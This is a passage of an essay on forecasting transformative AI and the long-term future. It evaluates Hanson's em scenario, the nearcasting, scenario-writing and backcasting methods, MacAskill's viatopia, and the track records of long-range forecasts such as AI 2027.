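Hanson, who worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, based the longer estimate on conversations with other experienced researchers. He asked them how far their own subfields had come in the past twenty years, and they typically said 5–10% of the way to human ability, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. He trusted these answers more than researchers' forecasts for AI as a whole, which usually gave thirty or forty years, because people know their own past work better than the future of their field. But he had to assume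 that each subfield would continue at the same pace. A single method that works in many subfields, such as training large neural networks, can make such an estimate far too long.

Human brain emulation remains distant. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Nobody has recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Researchers have made complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, and the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm wiring diagram to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. But even at $100 per neuron, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammals' neurons are harder to trace.

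A wiring diagram also isn't enough. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that it doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes, and researchers can't yet reliably work that out from structure alone. Researchers also don't know which other biological details an emulation needs. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that faithful models of brains with under a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, may be possible within the decade. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is probably a few decades away, which is consistent with Hanson's "within a century".

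His expectation about other AI now looks wrong. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a system can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled human. Its 2026 figures are about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) also discusses a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI and signs that AI may be starting to build itself, though it includes evidence that AI still struggles to run a business. During 2025, several forecasters in a comparison by the forecasting company FutureSearch moved their dates for AGI later, but everyone in the comparison who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

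These results don't prove that AI will soon do every job, but Hanson's scenario requires other AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. For that to happen now, AI progress would have to stall for decades or emulation research would have to speed up enormously.

AI might speed up emulation. The 2026 memo estimates that with AGI's help, people could build human ems in about six months if everything went well, but that over a year is more realistic. Technicians would still have to fix, slice, stain and image a whole brain, and would want to test the process on mice first. Long-term learning would be the hardest part to get right. Small chemical changes, such as those caused by common drugs, can alter how people learn and feel, so an inaccurate em might behave as if drunk or insane.

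The first ems would also be slow and expensive. The memo's central estimate is that one em would need about 20,000 advanced AI chips, costing $40,000 an hour, and could run at most about five times faster than a human. An hour of its work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of work by a senior human professional. If computing costs halved every two and a half years, the em would take 13 to 19 years to become as cheap as the human, and by then other AI would probably be cheaper than both. At five times human speed, Salamon's four-year lead would give the ems only twenty years to work on safety.

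Some people still hope to use ems to make AI safer. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a proposal to upload AI safety researchers and run them faster. According to the memo, the case for funding emulation now is strongest if a global ban on further AI development lasts long enough for ems to arrive. It puts the chance that there is such a ban and that ems would be useful at around 1%. Suppose the ban has the same chance of collapsing every month and ems take a year to build. A $100 million investment might bring them forward by about 0.3 months. This would raise the probability of ems arriving in time by less than 1%, even at the collapse rate that makes speed most valuable. So someone who believes it would be safer for ems to come first may still be unable to do much to make that happen.

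### What remains of the em scenario

Hanson hasn't abandoned the scenario and was still giving talks on *The Age of Em* in 2026. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he put human-level AI at least a century away, perhaps several, and said that the AI boom at the time looked much like earlier ones. He has more recently said that AI is the most likely cause of the next great transition, which leaves open whether ems come first.

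He also told AI Impacts that it was too early to build a field to study AI risk, and compared doing so to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. The same objection seems to apply to his own book if ems are a century away. He could reply that ems are a more concrete design than a future AI of unknown kind, and he did say that useful preparation usually starts from concrete designs, but a concrete design may still be the wrong one to prepare for.

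The book's conditional claims are as good as they were in 2016. If cheap ems arrived in a world without strong AI, we would have the same reasons to expect low wages and crowded em cities. But the claims are less useful now because that condition is less likely to hold. If ems arrive after other AI, their place in society could be very different, and they may never have an economy of their own. People might make them to preserve someone they love or to consult a particular person's judgement, but firms would have little reason to hire them.

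Some of Hanson's results don't depend on ems. His wage argument applies to any workers that employers can copy cheaply, so competition should push the price of AI work towards the cost of the hardware, unless a few companies own all the best models and keep the price higher. His growth argument also applies to any AI that lets factories produce workers as fast as they produce machines.

His claims about em psychology are much harder to transfer because they depend on ems being copies of people. Systems trained on human writing can sound like people, but that is weak evidence that they share our motives. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions closely, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary didn't mention. An em would either have the memory or know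 that it didn't.

Hanson's method of choosing one assumption and working out its consequences field by field can also still be used, but it is harder to apply to other AI. Economists can say something about what competing copies of an AI would cost to hire, but there is far less research on the goals those copies would have than there is on people. In 2019 Hanson recommended that futurists divide their attention among scenarios roughly according to how likely each is, with extra weight for extreme consequences. By that rule, the em era now deserves much less attention than it seemed to in 2016, and other forms of AI deserve much more.

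## Whether to map the path or the endpoint first

Futurists can use Hanson's rule to divide their attention among scenarios for the next transition, but it doesn't cover whether to begin with that transition or with the state in which civilisation finally settles. That choice doesn't follow from whether the future is path-dependent. Someone who thinks every route leads to the same place might still study the next twenty years first, because she will live to find out where she was wrong. If she thinks instead that the route decides everything, she might start with the possible endpoints to learn which differences between routes matter.

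### Forwards from the present

Holden Karnofsky suggests starting with "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions as if the key events happened in a world much like today's. His reason is practical, since many actions that would help if powerful AI arrived in one way would do harm if it arrived in another. He adapted the word from "nowcasting", as when analysts estimate who would win an election held today.

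Karnofsky's own nearcast concerns an imaginary company called Magma. Its leaders have good reason to believe that within about a year they could build AI able to automate most scientific research. They would train it much as companies train AI now, by rewarding it when people approve of what it does. They can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months to make it safer, without losing to a less careful rival. He then asks how Magma should use that time.

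A researcher who has an answer for today's world can ask how each expected difference would change that answer. Karnofsky also points out that the world will look most like today's if AI arrives soon, which is when people will have the least time to think. If researchers repeat the exercise every few years, they can see which of their recommendations keep changing.

The assumptions fit together awkwardly. If such powerful AI is a year away and the world still looks like ours, an enormous change must be about to happen suddenly, but Karnofsky expects a more gradual one. He uses the sudden case because it is easier to picture. Hanson simplified his baseline scenario for a similar reason, but he described the era after the transition, whereas Karnofsky stops where that era begins. A nearcast might help Magma decide how to test a dangerous system, but it would help little in working out who will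 own the galaxies.

Another method lets the world change, but only one year at a time. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote the most realistic history of 2022 he could, then treated it as true while writing a history of 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He observes that most authors instead choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas reality runs from past to future.

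Kokotajlo had meant to continue to the arrival of very powerful AI and beyond, but he says he "chickened out". In 2025 he and a team used the method again in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. They drew on trends, war games and comments from experts, and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality".

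### Backwards from the goal

In the early 1980s John Robinson, who worked on energy policy, named the opposite procedure "backcasting". The analyst chooses a desirable future, such as a country that runs on renewable energy in fifty years, and works backwards to find out whether it is feasible and what decisions it would require, and when. Robinson was reacting against forecasts that made growth in energy demand look inevitable by extending past trends. In *Essence of Backcasting* (1996), Karl Dreborg argued that the method suits complex, long-term problems where society needs a major change and present trends are part of the problem.

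Kokotajlo's remark about stories doesn't count against backcasting, because a backcaster doesn't claim that the chosen future will happen. Working backwards is particularly useful for finding deadlines. If coal power stations last forty years and a country wants none by 2080, it has to stop building them by 2040. The same reasoning works over much longer periods. If people want to settle the galaxy under agreed rules, they have to agree on them before the first colonists are out of reach, whenever that is.

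Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) examines the endpoint and sets aside how we might reach it. He imagines a "solved world" at technological maturity, where politics has gone well enough, machines do every job better than people, and people can reshape their own minds. Nobody would have to work, but Bostrom thinks the deeper problem is that much of what fills a leisured life would lose its point too. There is little reason to train for a marathon if a pill gives you the same body, or to spend an afternoon choosing furniture if a machine knows your taste better than you do.

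He thinks people could still have pleasure and rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could also take on artificial purposes, as players do when they accept the rules of a game, and they could honour traditions and relationships that nobody else could honour for them.

This is useful to someone deciding what to aim for, since many proposals for improving the world assume that life will be good once the practical problems are solved. It may also show what to protect along the way. If traditions and personal ties turn out to be among the main goods left in a solved world, losing them during a transition would do more harm than economists might expect. But the book gives no evidence about whether such a world is likely.

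### Ten likely steps

A story with many steps is unlikely to come true as a whole. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With 31 steps, it is about one in a thousand. Hanson put the chance that his account of the em era would prove fully accurate below that, and his book contains far more than 31 claims. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* describes how the outcomes that a forecast depends on multiply as it extends further into the future, until keeping track of them seems futile.

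The 11% figure depends on each step having an 80% chance given that the earlier steps happened. If each step has an 80% chance on its own, the chance of all ten could be anything from zero to 80%. It would be near the top of that range if the steps all depended on one thing, such as whether computing stays cheap, because they would tend to happen or fail together. Kokotajlo can't use this defence because he writes each year assuming the previous years went as described. His probabilities are therefore conditional, and we have to multiply them.

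Still, a scenario that gets some steps wrong can be mostly right. If the ten steps are independent, there is about a 68% chance that at least eight happen. Whether that is good enough depends on which ones fail. A scenario that is right about eight technical advances but wrong about the outcome of a coup could mislead readers about who ends up in power.

Several routes may also lead to the same result. If five ten-step routes would each produce a world government, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them works is about 43%. World government can therefore be more probable than any one detailed story about how it comes about.

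Kokotajlo knows that a full story is much less likely to be true than a few specific predictions, but he defends writing one in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Writing out every step can reveal plot holes that make a possibility less plausible than it seemed, or remove a vague suspicion that it was crazy. It can also help people who are talking past each other. Two people who argue about "fast" and "slow" progress may find, once each has written a story, that they disagree about something else.

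Writing a story can also raise questions that nobody had asked. Kokotajlo says he thought about how chatbots would describe their feelings only when his narrative reached a year in which millions of people would be asking them. He guessed that companies would first make chatbots deny having feelings and later try more interesting answers, and he now considers this partly right.

Writing a forecast as a story doesn't reveal every error, though. Kokotajlo expected AI assistants to play video games with their users. He had checked that each event in his story could follow from the last, but not whether anyone would pay for this feature. He now says a rough calculation would have kept him from predicting it, because images are very expensive for a model to process and the feature would bring in little extra revenue.

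A scenario is most useful for showing which steps the others depend on. If six of ten events assume plentiful computer chips, a researcher should investigate chip factories before anything else. This dependence is worth knowing about even if the scenario as a whole has an 11% chance of happening, and she can't learn about it from a list of separate forecasts.

### Goals without routes

Arguments about endpoints also depend on several conditions whose probabilities must be multiplied, even when the arguments leave those conditions unstated. Hanson's prediction that most of our distant descendants will live near subsistence requires that civilisation survives, that nobody controls reproduction everywhere, and that people keep passing on the traits that affect how many descendants they leave. If each condition has an 80% chance given the others, the prediction has about a 51% chance before counting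 any other doubts.

Endpoint arguments have one advantage over predictions of a path, because they don't depend on predicting when something will happen. The more time passes, the more likely it is that a predicted event will have happened, provided its yearly chance doesn't shrink too fast. A prediction of a long series of particular events becomes less likely to be right with each event added.

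The advantage of starting with the endpoint is much smaller for anyone who wants to act. A minister deciding this year whether to license a new AI system gets almost no help from a description of life in a solved world. Backcasters try to answer this objection by working out the route to the endpoint. Over fifty years they often can, because the route uses familiar technologies such as power stations and cables, but over several centuries it would depend on technologies that nobody can yet describe. Working backwards also doesn't make the route more likely to succeed. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance, the chance of completing all ten is about 11%, whether an analyst lists them forwards or backwards. The backcaster's better answer is that people who want to reach the goal can notice when a step fails and look for another route.

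Mapping the endpoint first helps only if the endpoint is a good one. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), William MacAskill observes that many of the utopias people have imagined since Plato's *Republic* look quite dystopian today, though the people who imagined them were confident. He expects wiser descendants to find any ideal society we might design just as abhorrent. A plan that reliably led to such a society would be worse than no plan.

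### A place to stop on the way

MacAskill instead proposes aiming for a "viatopia", a halfway stage at which society is on track for one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody yet knows which future that is. He compares us to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around. The "long reflection" that he and Toby Ord have promoted is one proposal for what a viatopia would be like.

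MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism and with the futurist Kevin Kelly's "protopianism", which means dealing with the most urgent problems one at a time without a larger plan. Karl Popper earlier called much the same approach "piecemeal engineering". MacAskill sees a lot to like in it, but he thinks superintelligent AI will bring many huge problems at once, and people will need some way to choose between them. For example, they will have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to become wiser and better coordinated. Someone who only tackles the most urgent problem may make quick gains that leave the long-term future worse.

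To describe a viatopia, MacAskill borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who used "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that a society might have primary goods too: material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and to avoid war. He adds conditions that would help a society steer, such as keeping many futures possible and letting better arguments win over time. MacAskill's *Better Futures* also covers more specific areas of work, including space governance and AI rights.

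A waystation adds steps, so the conjunction argument applies to it as well. If three final goals seem equally likely to be right, a civilisation that heads straight for one of them with a 90% chance of getting there has a 30% chance of reaching the right goal. If it aims for a viatopia first, it might have an 80% chance of reaching one, a 70% chance of then identifying the right goal, and a 90% chance of then reaching that goal. Its overall chance would be about 50%.

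If people in a viatopia had only a 40% chance of identifying the right goal, going there first would slightly lower the overall chance of success, to 29%. With these invented numbers, the detour is worthwhile if they would pick the right goal more than about 42% of the time, compared with 33% for a guess today. That is a modest requirement, though not a trivial one for anyone who doubts that reflection leads people to the same moral views.

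MacAskill calls his list provisional, and two of its items are in tension. He wants to keep a wide variety of futures possible, but he also wants enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the viatopian institutions. That stability is a form of lock-in. It may be the right kind, as a constitution can protect elections, but someone has to decide in advance which changes to make difficult. People will disagree about that for many of the same reasons they disagree about utopia.

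Recognising a viatopia, a society that is on track for a good future, also requires some theory of what comes after it. A rich and peaceful society might look ideal until one of its companies builds a weapon that no one can defend against. The idea is most useful as a nearer target for research on the path, because it is easier to ask whether a transition would leave people able to avoid war and correct their mistakes than to ask whether it leads to the best possible universe.

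### How far ahead people have seen

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains why Luke Muehlhauser learned little from the track record of forecasts covering ten years or more. Many of the forecasts are too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast was that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be operating sometime between 1971 and 1991. The early internet makes this correct if "wide access" means access for thousands of people, but not if it means access for billions. Hardly any forecasters gave probabilities either, and without them it is hard to judge accuracy. Someone who is right half the time has done well if she claimed 50% confidence, but badly if she claimed 90%.

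In 2018, Mullins completed a review of long-range forecasts that Muehlhauser had commissioned. Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about roughly when something would first happen, which can change how accurate a forecast appears. A forecast from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was a few per cent too high, or two or three years early if treated as a claim about timing. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the review, so a hit rate calculated this way can't settle much. The forecasts he quotes from it extend at most 36 years ahead.

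Another exercise encouraged Karnofsky more. He asked researchers at the consultancy Arb to score old predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and concluded that the record of futurists seems "fine". The programmer Dan Luu thought this verdict too generous. In 2022 Luu graded well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia and found that all of them had poor records, so Luu added a few better forecasters from memory for comparison. Those who did well tended to know their subject in detail, while those who did badly applied a few big ideas to everything.

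Luu's way of choosing forecasters is fairer than starting with three authors who are famous partly for their foresight. But much of the disagreement is about how to score vague predictions, and more data of the same kind wouldn't resolve it. The evidence also only covers forecasts up to about fifty years ahead. For example, Asimov's best-known forecast, a 1964 essay, described the world of 2014.

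The best-designed long-range study avoids most of these problems. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997 for the next five, ten and 25 years. Both groups estimated the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also judged whether borders would change or regions break away.

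Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| | New nuclear powers | Borders and secessions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the next 25 years | 42 | 40 |
| Changes that happened | 5 (12%) | 9 (23%) |
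| Specialists' average score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Error added per extra year of range | 0.002 | 0.005 |

A forecaster who knew in advance how often such changes would happen, and gave that figure every time, would have scored about 0.08 on the nuclear questions and 0.13 on the borders. So both groups knew something about which countries would change. Specialists were clearly better on nuclear weapons but had no advantage on borders, where error also grew two and a half times as fast. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up analysis, found that even at 25 years, if you picked one country that had gone nuclear and one that hadn't, the nuclear specialists had given the first a higher probability about 97% of the time.

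This is good but limited evidence that some things can be foreseen 25 years ahead. The five nuclear changes come from only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, because Pakistan and North Korea appeared in both years' questions. Only 15 of the forecasters were nuclear specialists. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, describes even these predictions as medium-term.

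Tetlock and colleagues also recalculated the scores for histories that didn't happen. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had obtained a bomb before 2022, but would have vanished if there had been a nuclear war. Their lead may therefore not hold for great transitions, which are more like the war than like the slow spread of a technology. In 1997 the forecasters also gave probabilities of nuclear war over fifty and a hundred years, but nobody can finish scoring those until 2097.

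The records are much shorter for faster-moving subjects. Most questions in Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project covered one to six months. Muehlhauser reports that ordinary forecasters in the project did no better than chance on one measure when predicting about a year ahead, while the best did substantially better and were about as accurate at a year as at four months. The State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own twelve-month predictions and counts 33 full hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

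### Grading the year-by-year stories

*What 2026 looks like* has the longest track record of any detailed AI scenario, at five years. Kokotajlo wrote it before ChatGPT existed, and he foresaw models that write notes to themselves before answering, and then groups of AI agents that check each other's work. He also predicted that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that he expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022, and that he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. The flood of AI propaganda he expected by now hasn't clearly arrived, and political factions haven't withdrawn into separate internets as he predicted.

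Nobody can calculate a proper hit rate for this essay, because few of its predictions were numerical. It is also a single essay, and people talk about it partly because its predictions turned out well. If a hundred people had written such stories in 2021, we would expect to hear about the best of them.

Kokotajlo's team made *AI 2027* easier to grade. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, progress on numerical measures was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed. The estimate uses 15 predictions, seven of them about computing power. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The team had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software problems, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The score rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain.

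The team uses the speed to shift its dates. The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, starting about 21 months after publication and ending after about 33. At 65% of the scenario's speed, those intervals become roughly 32 and 51 months, which would move the start to late 2027 and the end to mid-2029. The team adds about another year to the end and somewhat less to the start to allow for slower growth in computing and staff.

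*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates that, as of August 2026, reality was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. Some of the older predictions, including the benchmark scores from mid-2025, had been dropped by then, so part of the improvement may be due to the change in questions. The scenario's writers assigned all of these grades themselves, and the record so far covers only 16 months.

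Shifting the dates makes sense if the story has the right events in the right order and only the speed is wrong. But the authors call their section on mid-2026 "more of a miss". In it, the Chinese government recognizes the importance of AI, merges the country's main projects and makes computing power a priority, and as far as they can tell this hasn't happened. Moving the dates back doesn't fix that kind of error, because the government may never do these things.

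Both scenarios have been more accurate about what AI systems can do than about how governments and political movements respond. If that pattern holds, people who map the path will predict the technical steps best, but the lasting effects of a transition may depend more on who gains power during it. However, two scenarios by the same lead author are weak evidence for a general rule, and not all the errors were political. Kokotajlo also expected new chip factories to open faster than they did.

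### Which questions can wait

Predictions about paths have been checked only over periods of up to 16 months, five years, 25 years or about 50 years, depending on the subject, and a careful forecaster of AI politics has reason to trust her predictions only over the shorter periods. This doesn't make endpoint arguments better, because no one has ever been able to check a prediction about where civilisation finally settles. Support for endpoint arguments has to come from physics or from a well-tested mechanism such as natural selection, and it is strongest for the few features that physics or such a mechanism can determine.

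The choice also depends on who else will do the research. *Which questions can't we punt* prompted a debate about questions that become urgent only late in the transition to powerful AI. If later researchers will do more than a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, work on it today adds very little. One reader replied that we can rarely be sure this later work will happen. If there is a 50% chance that it won't, research today has about half the value it would have if nobody else were going to do it.

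Questions about the final goal are the ones we have most reason to defer, because people in a secure, reflective society would have far more time and far better information than we do to decide how to live in a solved world. But a government or company might fix the answer before they get the chance. If we give that a 20% probability, endpoint research today keeps about a fifth of its value, which could still be a lot because so few people study the subject.

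Most of that value lies in finding out which arrangements could become permanent early, such as rules for claiming star systems or the instructions given to AI that enforces a constitution. A rough survey of endpoints is enough to list them, and it takes much less work than mapping an era in detail. So there is a good case for doing the survey first, then using nearcasts and scenarios to ask which of these arrangements could come up within the next decade or two, a period over which people have shown some ability to forecast. The finer details of the endpoint can wait as long as decisions about these arrangements remain open.
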